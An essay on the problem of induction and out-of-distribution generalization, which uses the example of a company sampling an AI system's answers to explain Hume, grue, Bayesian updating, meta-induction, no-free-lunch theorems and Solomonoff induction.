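# Reasoning from a sample to unobserved cases: induction, probability and extrapolation out of distribution

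## Samples, distributions and the terms of the question

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. People use it when they expect bread to nourish them because earlier bread did, and doctors use it when they prescribe a drug that was tested on other patients. The philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies such inferences, and philosophers still disagree about the answer. Probability theory and statistics later provided exact methods for the part of the problem in which new cases come from the same source as the old ones and in the same way. Cases that differ in kind from everything observed are harder. Researchers in machine learning, where computer programs learn rules from examples, study them under the name "out-of-distribution generalization", and much of what we can learn from testing an AI system depends on them.

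This section uses an invented example to introduce its terms. A company runs an AI system that answers written requests, and in March its users send 50,000 of them. The company picks 1,000 at random, and reviewers read the system's answers to these and find none harmful. (Assume that the reviewers make no mistakes.) Someone now asks what to expect from the next request, from the next million requests, from a new kind of request that will arrive once the company lets the system move money between users' bank accounts, and from the next version of the system.

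### Deduction and induction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that in a good deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In a good inductive argument, the premises support the conclusion to some degree, usually expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If all 1,000 answers in a sample were harmless, it follows deductively that the 417th was, but not that the 1,001st will be, because a harmful answer could come after 1,000 harmless ones without contradiction.

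In the simplest inductive pattern, the premise is that all observed instances of A have been B, and the conclusion is that the next instance of A will be B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this simple enumerative induction. An argument can go from the particular to the general without being inductive, although induction is often described that way. An earlier version of the same entry gives a deductive example: New York is east of the Mississippi, Delaware is east of the Mississippi, so everything that is either New York or Delaware is east of the Mississippi. Induction also doesn't need a general conclusion, since the inference from 1,000 answers to the next one never passes through a general law. John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap, in different ways, took this step from particulars to another particular to be the primary form of induction.

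Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, add a warning about comparing induction with deduction. Deduction is a relation between statements and does not settle what a person should believe. Someone who notices that their premises entail an absurdity may do better to drop a premise than to accept the conclusion. So it is a little unfair to criticize induction for failing a standard that no method of forming beliefs meets.

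### Sample, population and distribution

The 1,000 requests with their answers are the sample. The 50,000 requests from March are the population, the whole set of cases that the company drew from. Because the company drew at random from a complete list, it can make the sampling error as small as it likes by drawing more requests. Reading all 50,000 answers would eliminate this error, but none of the four questions is about March.

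W. Edwards Deming based a criticism of statistical practice on this gap. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) separated enumerative studies, which estimate how many units in an existing list have some property, from analytic studies, which guide action on the process that produced the list. Assaying a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is enumerative, while comparing two varieties of wheat is analytic, because the farmer cares about future harvests. A complete count would answer an enumerative question but not an analytic one. Deming also held that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem, because nobody can collect enough data to predict future conditions.

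No list of future requests exists, so theorists use a distribution instead, which is the set of probabilities with which a source produces its possible cases. Perhaps 30% of the requests concern programming, 2% concern medicine, and one in 100,000 concerns some obscure poison. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) sets out the standard assumption that every example comes independently from the same distribution. Independence means that, once the distribution is fixed, no draw affects another. The paper uses the example of handwritten digits, which one can safely treat as an independent sample from the "population" of all handwritten digits. The theory allows the distribution to have any shape and does not require anyone to know it, but in the simplest case that Harman and Kulkarni describe, the same distribution must govern both the data and the new cases.

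Deming's complaint applies to that requirement. Learning theorists can prove guarantees about unseen cases if they assume that the source stays the same. The 1,000 answers do not show whether it will, because that depends on users, companies and the world.

### From the next request to the next version

If the next request arrives this afternoon from the same users, for the same purposes, it is in distribution, meaning that it comes from the distribution that produced the sample. Of the questions in the example, the one about this request requires the smallest step beyond the sample.

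The next million requests may also be in distribution, but they will include kinds of request the sample lacks. A kind that makes up one in 100,000 requests has a 99% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and will turn up about ten times in a million. The distribution can also drift while the million requests arrive, because users learn what the system can do, the news changes what they ask about, and a few of them may start trying to break it.

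The support of a distribution is the set of cases it can produce. The question about the obscure poison is improbable but inside the support, while an order to transfer money before the company has connected any bank account is outside it. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses support to classify the ways new cases can differ from old ones. Like most of this literature, the paper is about a program that learns from training examples, but the terms apply equally to a person who learns from test results.

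In the mildest departure, the mix of requests changes but the support does not. Suppose medical requests grow from 2% of the traffic to 40%, and no single request becomes more than twenty times as probable as before. Harmful answers can then become at most twenty times as frequent, provided that the system treats each request as it did in March. The bound holds even though these cases are out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the sample did. Outside the support there is no such bound. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) observes that no amount of sampling reveals the right labels for cases there; reading the answers to the other 49,000 requests from March would teach the company nothing about bank transfers. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed unless one assumes some relationship between the old cases and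 the new. Netanyahu and colleagues also identify an intermediate situation, in which each component has occurred but the combination has not. For example, the system may have handled questions in Welsh and questions about chemistry, but never a chemistry question in Welsh.

With the next version, the system itself changes. The company could get a new sample by sending the new version the same 1,000 requests, but until it does, it has no observations of that version. Here each version counts as one case, and the 1,000 clean answers all come from a single version.

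The distance therefore grows from the next request to the next version, though the order is rough, because a new version that differs only by one corrected spelling error is surely closer to the tested system's record than bank transfers are. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) offers a formal counterpart of this distance for a class of language models, an "extrapolation uncertainty" that is zero on the training support and increases with distance from it.

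### Interpolation, extrapolation and the differences that matter

In everyday use, interpolation is inference to cases between the observed ones, and extrapolation is inference to cases beyond them. The distinction is clear enough with one measured quantity. Someone who has weighed children aged four and eight interpolates to estimate the weight of a six-year-old and extrapolates to estimate the weight of a forty-year-old man. The distinction is no longer clear for requests to an AI system, because they vary in thousands of respects.

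The usual geometric definition relies on the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points (for points on a flat board, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. With 100 dimensions, that is some eleven trillion. They found the same pattern in real photographs. The trained network they used represents each image internally as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers at random, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside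 the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, 1% did. Networks of this sort classify new photographs well, even though by this definition they are extrapolating nearly all the time.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed part of this. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, just before the output, most test cases did lie inside the hull. But closeness to the training cases tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, so hull membership was the wrong thing to measure there too.

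The hull can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a point inside it can lie outside the support of the training distribution. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes networks trained only on inputs of 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those two values. Predicting at a value in between, such as one half, is interpolation by any geometric standard, but each network behaved differently there, depending on the random numbers that started its training.

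A looser definition is more useful. From here on, extrapolation means inference to cases that differ from the sample in a respect that might matter, and interpolation means inference to cases that do not. "Might matter" is necessarily vague, because every later case differs from the sample in some respect. The 1,001st request, for example, at least has a later date than the thousand in the sample. Deming made the same point about experiments, whose exact conditions will never recur. If any difference blocked inference, induction would be impossible. Most differences are harmless, and the task is to identify the ones that are not.

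Deming described a case of each kind. A railway hauling iron ore pellets ran tests for two years and found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The engineers and accountants used the result in the following years because their knowledge of the railway made them confident that it would still hold. Deming said that statistical theory could not have predicted that it would. An airline wrote to him that nine of its new aircraft would have 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service. Deming asked how past tests could cover every future condition, and decided to require the experts in any study to state in advance the ranges of stress that the tests would cover.

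### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far 1,000 clean answers should move someone's opinion. It requires at least two rival hypotheses. Suppose the company considers only two for requests like those in March: a low rate of one harmful answer in 100,000, and a high rate of one in 1,000.

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. At the low rate, the probability of 1,000 harmless answers in a row is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is 0.99. At the high rate it is 0.999 to the same power, or 0.37. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, about 2.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states the rule in terms of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis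 are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who began at even odds ends at 2.7 to 1 in favour of the low rate, a probability of 73%. Someone who gave the low rate only a 10% chance starts from odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 0.3 to 1, or 23%. The two can agree on the likelihood ratio, which is arithmetic once they accept independence, and still disagree about the system because their priors differ. The ratio also depends heavily on the high rate chosen for comparison. Had it been one in 100, the same clean test would have favoured the low rate by about 23,000 to 1.

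Now compare the hypothesis that the system never gives a harmful answer to anything with the hypothesis that it never gives one to requests like those in March but mishandles half of all bank transfers. Both make 1,000 clean answers certain, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The company could tell the two apart by testing some transfers, but not by repeating the test it has already run. Until it tests transfers, whatever it believes about them rests on something other than these 1,000 answers.

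### Reliable, justified, confident

Someone who asks whether the company's inference is good may be asking whether the method behind it is reliable, whether the person who draws it is justified, or how confident that person should be. People often fail to distinguish these questions.

Harman and Kulkarni define a method's reliability as the statistical likelihood that its conclusions are correct. The rule "after 1,000 clean tests, expect the next answer to be harmless" is reliable if the next answer is usually harmless on the occasions when people apply it. Its reliability depends heavily on which occasions we count, since the rule could do very well on ordinary traffic and badly on requests from people looking for a weakness.

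Justification concerns a person's belief and its grounds. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed reducing it to reliability, so that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reviews two famous difficulties. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. A reliable process produced the belief, but most people judge it unjustified. In the opposite case, a demon feeds people perceptions exactly like ours, all of them false. Their process is unreliable, yet their beliefs seem as well grounded as anyone's. A reviewer who reasons carefully from 1,000 transcripts that a colleague has forged is in much the same position. Some of Goldman's followers reply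 that people judge justification by consulting a mental list of methods with good track records, while others deny that the demon's victims are justified at all. Either way, "justified" and "reliable" do not mean the same thing in ordinary use.

The 73% above is a degree of confidence. It describes the evidence and the prior, and may not correspond to anything in the system itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* illustrates this with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. The probability of heads is one half relative to the evidence, but physically it is either 0 or 1. Similarly, the next version may be certain to mishandle a given transfer or certain not to, while a person with no evidence either way can be fully justified in being 50% confident that it will.

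Calibration relates confidence to reliability by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies. About 70% of the forecasts that someone makes at 70% should come true. Anyone can check this for forecasts about the next request, because the outcomes arrive within the day. Forecasts about next versions can be checked only a few times a year, and a good record on the daily forecasts is limited evidence about them because it is a sample from a different kind of question.

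## Hume's argument, the grue problem and the main replies

Hume gave his argument twice, first in the section *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Someone who has always found bread nourishing expects the next loaf to nourish too. In the *Treatise*, Hume asked whether that kind of expectation comes from reason or from imagination. He did not want people to give it up. In the *Enquiry*, he wrote that as an agent he was "quite satisfied", but as a philosopher he wanted to learn the foundation of the inference.

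### Hume's dilemma

The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has eight premises:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative (it uses pure reasoning, as mathematics does) or probable (it relies on experience).
2. The inference from past bread to the next loaf presupposes the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
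4. One can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction.
5. Every probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle.
6. An argument for a principle may not presuppose the same principle.
7. If there is no argument for the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from premises to conclusion in any inference that presupposes it.
8. An inference without such a chain of reasoning is not justified.

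Premises 3 and 4 rule out a demonstrative argument for the uniformity principle, and premises 5 and 6 rule out a probable one. Since there is no other kind of argument, the principle has no support, and neither does the expectation about the next loaf.

Hume supported premise 4 with examples of what we can conceive, such as something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, or trees that flourish in December and decay in May. For premise 5, he observed that all reasoning from experience supposes that the future will conform to the past, so anyone who defends this supposition by citing its past success is "going in a circle".

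Hume also considered the reply that bread nourishes because of a hidden power, which we can rely on once experience has revealed it. But experience shows only that those particular loaves had the power at that time, so we still have to ask whether the next thing that looks like bread has it too. The same question arises about starch in modern chemistry. A chemist can test the next loaf for starch, but expects starch to keep nourishing people because it did so before.

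Hume attributed the inference to custom, or habit. If reason produced it, he argued, one instance should be enough, just as a geometer who has studied one circle knows what holds of all circles. But people who expect little after one instance expect a great deal after a hundred exactly like it, and repetition forms habits. Don Garrett and David Owen therefore read the argument as a thesis about human psychology that doesn't need premise 8. Most readers have taken it as an argument for scepticism.

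Immanuel Kant denied premise 3 because he held that pure reasoning can establish some truths about the world that are not true by definition. P. F. Strawson in effect denied premise 8. He argued in 1952 that calling an inductive conclusion reasonable just means that it meets our usual standards of evidence, and that asking whether those standards are reasonable is like asking whether a country's legal system as a whole is legal. But he conceded that whether induction will keep succeeding is a question of fact, and most readers of Hume want that question answered.

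### Green and grue

Even if we grant the uniformity principle, we still don't know what to expect, as Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Pick a future time t, say the start of 2050. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour, because those examined before 2050 would always be green and the rest would always be blue.

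Every emerald examined so far was green and was examined before 2050, so each was also grue. The simplest inductive pattern goes from "all observed A have been B" to "the next A will be B". If B is "green", the prediction is that an emerald first examined in 2051 will be green. If B is "grue", the prediction is that it will be blue. The two arguments have the same form and use the same observations, but their predictions contradict each other.

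Hume asked whether we may generalise at all, and Goodman asked which generalisation to make. The uniformity principle doesn't answer Goodman's question, because the future always resembles the past in some respects and differs in others. For example, a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on all later ones. The company with 1,000 harmless answers has the same difficulty with bank transfers.

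As with the bank transfers, Bayes' rule does not help us choose between the hypotheses. Observing green emeralds raises the probability of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" but does not change the odds between them. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz explains in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) why the increase can mislead. Each hypothesis becomes more probable because the part about examined emeralds has turned out true. The axioms of probability alone don't imply that the part about unexamined emeralds becomes more probable. Observing green emeralds would equally raise the probability of "the examined emeralds are green and the moon is made of green cheese".

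Most people's first reply is that "grue" is artificial and complicated because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that a predicate's complexity depends on the vocabulary one starts from. He introduced a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to a thing if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". For them, the definition of "green" would mention a time, and "grue" would need no definition.

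The symmetry holds, but only between the definitions. We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue we also need to know whether anyone examined it before t. This difference comes from how human eyes work, so it gives no reason to expect unexamined emeralds to match the colours we pick out. Goodman proposed preferring predicates that people have often used in past predictions, which favours "green" but again relies on the past. Schurz holds that induction should transfer only qualitative properties, the ones that stay the same from case to case. He grants that Goodman's symmetry makes "qualitative" depend on language and leaves that problem for separate treatment. We surely should reject grue, but the reason has to come from an assumption about the world, because neither the emeralds nor the form of the argument provides one.

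Some philosophers conclude that premise 2 is wrong and that there is no single uniformity principle. Elliott Sober accused Hume of wrongly inferring "there is one thing that every induction presupposes" from "every induction presupposes something about the world". John Norton goes further and denies that induction has any universal rules. If each inference has its own local assumption, we can defend one assumption using an inference that relies on another, and so avoid the circle. But every such defence is an induction with assumptions of its own, so the circle becomes a regress. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) notes this regress in discussing theorems that restate Hume's problem for learning algorithms.

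### Popper's science without induction

Karl Popper accepted Hume's conclusion and denied that science needs induction. On his account, scientists propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. If a hypothesis entails that a metal will melt at a certain temperature and the metal doesn't, it follows deductively that the hypothesis is false. Popper held that passing tests, however many, doesn't make a hypothesis true or probable and shows only that it hasn't been refuted so far.

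This describes fairly well how a theory can fail, but it is much less helpful to someone who has to act, because at any time many hypotheses remain unrefuted and some of them contradict one another. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", for example, have passed exactly the same tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wesley Salmon for the objection that practical decisions seem to need more than deduction, because people must choose among the unrefuted hypotheses.

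Popper called some hypotheses better "corroborated" than others, meaning roughly that they had passed more severe tests. Suppose an engineer builds a bridge according to the best corroborated theory of materials. If corroboration is only a record of how the theory did in past tests, it gives no reason to expect this bridge to stand. If it does give a reason, the engineer is inferring future success from past success, which is induction. Engineers also don't choose theories by whether they have been refuted. They still use Newton's mechanics, which physicists refuted long ago, wherever they expect its errors to be small.

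### Letting induction vouch for itself

Other philosophers deny premise 6, at least for rule-circular arguments, which use a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Everyone agrees that a premise-circular argument, whose conclusion is among its premises, is worthless. The argument "most inductive inferences have succeeded, so most inductive inferences succeed" is rule-circular, because its premise covers only past inferences and it uses induction to reach a conclusion about inferences in general.

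Defenders of using induction to justify induction often rely on a view like Goldman's, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, if induction is reliable, a person who uses it to conclude that it is reliable is justified in believing so. Defenders also point out that deduction is no easier to justify. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts "p" and "if p then q" but refuses to conclude "q". Achilles keeps adding premises for the tortoise to accept, but none of them makes the tortoise draw the conclusion.

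In 1963 Salmon objected that an absurd rule can pass the same test. A counterinductivist expects the opposite of what has happened so far. Counterinductive inferences have mostly failed, so the counterinductivist concludes, by counterinduction, that they will mostly succeed from now on. This argument has a true premise and is circular in the same way as the inductivist's.

Counterinduction need not fail, either. Schurz gives the example of the endless series 0, 1, 0, 1, … and a simple inductive rule that predicts whichever digit has been more frequent so far, or 1 at the start and after a tie. This rule is always wrong, so a counterinductive rule that predicts the opposite digit is always right. (A subtler inductive rule would predict the alternation.) If the whole world worked this way, counterinduction would be reliable, and the appeal to reliability would justify it instead of induction.

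David Papineau replies that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It cannot persuade a sceptic or a counterinductivist, but it lets people who already use induction check that their beliefs are consistent. Induction could have failed this check. If most past inductions had gone wrong, inductive reasoning would now count against relying on induction. But passing the check doesn't distinguish a good rule from a bad one, which a solution to Hume's problem must do.

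### Reichenbach's bet

Hans Reichenbach agreed with Hume that we have no reason to think the conclusion of an inductive inference true, but he denied premise 8. In 1938 he proposed a weaker kind of justification that does not require such a reason. A doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient still has a reason to operate if nothing else could. Reichenbach held that we have the same kind of reason to use induction, because it will succeed if any method can.

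He took the aim of induction to be finding the limit of a frequency, the value on which the proportion of nourishing loaves, say, settles as the number of loaves grows without end. His "straight rule" uses the proportion observed so far as the estimate. If a limit exists, then by definition the observed proportion eventually comes within any margin we choose and stays there. The rule's estimate is that very proportion, so it must approach the limit. If no limit exists, no method can find one. (Some series have none. Write one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, doubling each time, and the proportion of 1s swings between about a third and about two thirds forever.)

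The proof is correct, but it works for too many rules. Any rule that adds to the observed proportion a correction that shrinks to zero approaches the same limit. For example, a person could estimate 0% until the billionth loaf and use the observed proportion from then on. After a thousand nourishing loaves, this person would still expect the next one not to nourish, and Reichenbach's argument would support this rule as well as the straight rule. Reichenbach answered that the straight rule is simpler to handle and carries the smallest risk. Simplicity here is a matter of convenience, and on the claim about risk, Schurz notes that there is no general proof that one of these rules approaches the limit faster than the rest.

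It is also doubtful that people want limits. They want to know about the next loaf, and the claim that induction succeeds if any method does is false for that aim. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, retells Salmon's counterexample of an oracle who foresees every event in a world too disorderly for induction. A result that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows the same thing without an oracle. For any ordinary prediction method, one can construct a series in which each event is the opposite of what the method predicts. The method always fails on this series, but a second method that works out the first one's prediction and reverses it always succeeds.

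Reichenbach replied that an inductivist would notice the oracle's record and begin to trust the oracle. He never showed that such a strategy could match the best predictor in every possible world.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz took up that idea using results from machine learning. His approach, meta-induction, applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. Like Reichenbach, Schurz denies premise 8 and argues that we can have good reason to use a method because it is optimal, even if nobody can show that it is reliable.

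He describes a game. In each round, several methods predict the next event, such as tomorrow's weather coded as a number between 0 and 1. Each method then gets a score between 0 and 1 for how close it came, and its success rate is its average score so far. A method can be a formula, a human expert or a supposed clairvoyant. The methods are "accessible", meaning that the meta-inductivist sees all their predictions and records before predicting.

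The obvious strategy of copying whichever method has the best record can fail badly. Some methods may get worse as soon as people copy them, as when a stock tip attracts so many buyers that it creates a bubble and the price crashes. In one of Schurz's simulations, a cautious version of the strategy chose among four methods, each of which predicted wrongly exactly when the strategy copied it. The strategy's success rate fell towards zero, while the four methods averaged three quarters.

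A weighted average avoids this trap. Each method's weight depends on its "attractivity", which is its success rate minus the meta-inductivist's. In the simplest version, Bakshi explains, the weight equals the attractivity, or zero if the attractivity is negative. Suppose the meta-inductivist's success rate is 0.65 and three forecasters have rates of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. Their weights are then 0.15, 0.05 and 0. If they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for tomorrow's value, the meta-inductivist predicts (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.20, which is 0.8.

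Regret is the gap between the best accessible method's success rate and the meta-inductivist's, and a short proof shows that it cannot stay large. Call a method's lead the number of points by which its total score exceeds the meta-inductivist's, or zero if it is behind, and add up the squares of the leads. In one round, no method can gain or lose more than one point on the meta-inductivist. The proof assumes that the penalty for an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the separate penalties. It follows that if each method's gain or loss in a round is multiplied by its lead at the start of that round, the products sum to zero or less. With m methods, the sum of squares therefore grows by at most m per round. After n rounds it is at most m × n, so no lead exceeds √(mn), and the regret per round is at most √(m/n), a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows.

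Schurz prefers weights that rise exponentially with attractivity, for which the guarantee is:

meta-inductivist's success rate ≥ best accessible success rate − 1.78 × √(ln m / n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With 10 methods, regret is at most about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and below 0.01 after 100,000. These bounds hold for every possible series of events, including random series, series without limits and series designed by an adversary, and the proof does not assume uniformity.

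The theorem guarantees only relative performance. If every accessible method is poor, a meta-inductivist who matches the best of them may be poor too. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, allows that induction may be only the "best of a bad lot" in a world hostile to it. The theorem does not make any single prediction true or even probable. Its guarantee is also weak early on, since after 10 rounds with 10 methods it allows a regret of up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The basic theorem also assumes a fixed, finite set of methods, but people keep inventing new ones. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Pool of Strategies*, argues that the justification needs a kind of optimality that still holds as the set grows.

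This argument supports meta-induction, but Hume asked about ordinary inductions, such as expecting bread to nourish us because it has done so before. Schurz therefore adds a second step. Ordinary inductive methods have so far predicted much better than their rivals, so the meta-inductivist gives them most of the weight, and we are justified in continuing to favour them. Schurz says this is not circular, because their track record is an observation and the case for meta-induction is mathematical.

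Philosophers disagree about whether this works. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, finds that the argument comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction. One qualification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the argument supports following ordinary induction for the next prediction at most, and only if induction's weight is so large that the meta-inductivist predicts nearly the same thing. If another method began to do better, the meta-inductivist's predictions would diverge from those of ordinary induction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, examines the second step and finds no convincing argument that justifying meta-induction also justifies ordinary induction.

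Bakshi's objection is more fundamental because it brings back the grue problem. A method could make the same predictions as ordinary induction up to today and the opposite one tomorrow. Because its record is identical, it gets exactly the same weight. If these two are the only methods in the set, the exponential version predicts a value halfway between green and blue for tomorrow's emerald. Schurz would exclude such methods because they are more complex, meaning that a computer needs a longer program to carry them out. Bakshi answers that excluding them from the start amounts to assuming that their predictions will not turn out to be right. That is an inductive assumption, and the argument was attractive mainly because it needed none. The theorem gives anyone who already has a sensible set of methods a good reason to combine them in this way, but it cannot be used to determine which methods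 are sensible.

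## Why data alone do not select a prediction, and what simplicity adds

Every set of observations has hypotheses that fit it but disagree about unseen cases, as "green" and "grue" do. Equally many of these hypotheses support each possible prediction about an unseen case. Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version whose proof needs only multiplication.

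### Counting the functions that fit

A function can be written as a table that lists one output for each possible input. If there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and we have observed the outputs for m of the inputs, the observations fix m rows of the table. Each of the other n − m rows can hold any of the k values, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Choosing a value for one unobserved input fixes one more row, which leaves k^(n−m−1) of those functions. This number is the same for every value, so each possible output for that input appears in 1/k of the functions that fit.

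In the authors' example, the inputs and outputs of a function f are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to predict f(0). The data don't specify the outputs for the other 16 inputs, so 19^16 functions fit, about 288 quintillion. About 15 quintillion of them give f(0) = 0, and the same number give each of the other 18 values.

Most people would still answer 0, because they think of f₁(x) = x. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, also fits the data exactly, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so f₂ predicts 9.

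According to statistical learning theory, a small set of candidate formulas is unlikely to contain one that matches a large sample by luck and then fails on new cases, an error called overfitting. But limiting the number of formulas doesn't rule out f₂. There are 361 formulas of the form a₁x + a₀, and only f₁ fits the three observations. There are also 361 formulas of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and only f₂ fits. The two classes are equally small, and the theory doesn't determine which of them contains a good approximation to the truth. Allowing all 130,321 cubic formulas doesn't help, because 19 of them fit and they give 19 different values for f(0). We also can't always choose the formula of lowest degree, because that rule fails badly for the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

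Bayes' rule does not select a value for f(0) either. If all 19^19 functions start with equal probability, the rule eliminates those that the data contradict and leaves the rest equally probable, so each value of f(0) still has probability 1/19. Testing has the same limit. If someone draws functions that fit the data at random, tests each on a few more inputs, and keeps the first one that passes, its values are still random on every input outside the data and the tests.

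To do better than 1/19, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one prediction over others that fit the data equally well.

### Learning which bias to have

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to learning from experience which biases work. If each of the 19^19 functions is given a number, a series of learning problems is also a table, with the problem's place in the series as the input and the number of its correct function as the output. Revealing the complete answers to the first hundred problems fixes only a hundred rows. Every function is still the answer to problem 101 in an equal share of the tables that fit those rows.

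They illustrate the point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one function. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that give the right output survive. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all survivors have functions that give the right outputs for those three. If the first generation contained every function in equal numbers, only one in nineteen of them will survive a new input on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Selection can only amplify a bias that the first generation already had.

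### What the theorems leave standing

David Wolpert, who published early theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald examine this conclusion with an example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three and three errors in the last, so it is right half the time on average over the eight histories.

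The arithmetic is correct, but this average gives all eight histories the same weight. Equal weights describe a world in which each morning is a fair coin toss. Earlier mornings then carry no information about later ones, so all methods do equally badly. Wolpert held that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the true weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify the equal weights, and even the assumption that possible worlds have probabilities at all.

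A weaker theorem holds without weights. Every rule that predicts from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well, so no such rule is best everywhere.

Many standard algorithms, however, need a model as well as data. The model is a set of candidate hypotheses, or a prior over them, that the user supplies. One such algorithm chooses the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the sample. If the set is small and the sample large, its choice will probably do almost as well as the best candidate in the set on new cases from the same distribution. An algorithm that chose the candidate with the most errors would have no such guarantee, so the two are not equivalent. In the example with 19 inputs, someone who has good reason to believe that f has the form a₁x + a₀ can be certain after two observations that f(0) = 0.

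The theorems do not undermine that inference, but the reason for believing in the form must come from something other than the observations, even when that reason is simplicity. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg argues that the relevant simplicity is a property of whole sets of hypotheses, and that learning theory gives no absolute justification for choosing any particular set.

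### Solomonoff's mixture of all programs

Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the advice to prefer simple explanations. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned it into an exact method of prediction meant to work for any subject.

We write the observations as a string of bits, for example 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. The hypotheses are all the programs that some fixed general-purpose computer can run. Each program is also a string of bits, and a program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. This weight is the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. We then discard every program whose output contradicts the observations. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the combined weight of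 the remaining programs that print 0 next, divided by the combined weight of all remaining programs that print a next bit.

Suppose we have seen eight green emeralds, each recorded as a 0, and only two programs matter. One has 10 bits and prints 0 forever, and the other has 14 bits and prints eight 0s followed by 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, so the probability that the next emerald is green is 16/17, or 94%.

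A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a thousand random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain the digits themselves.

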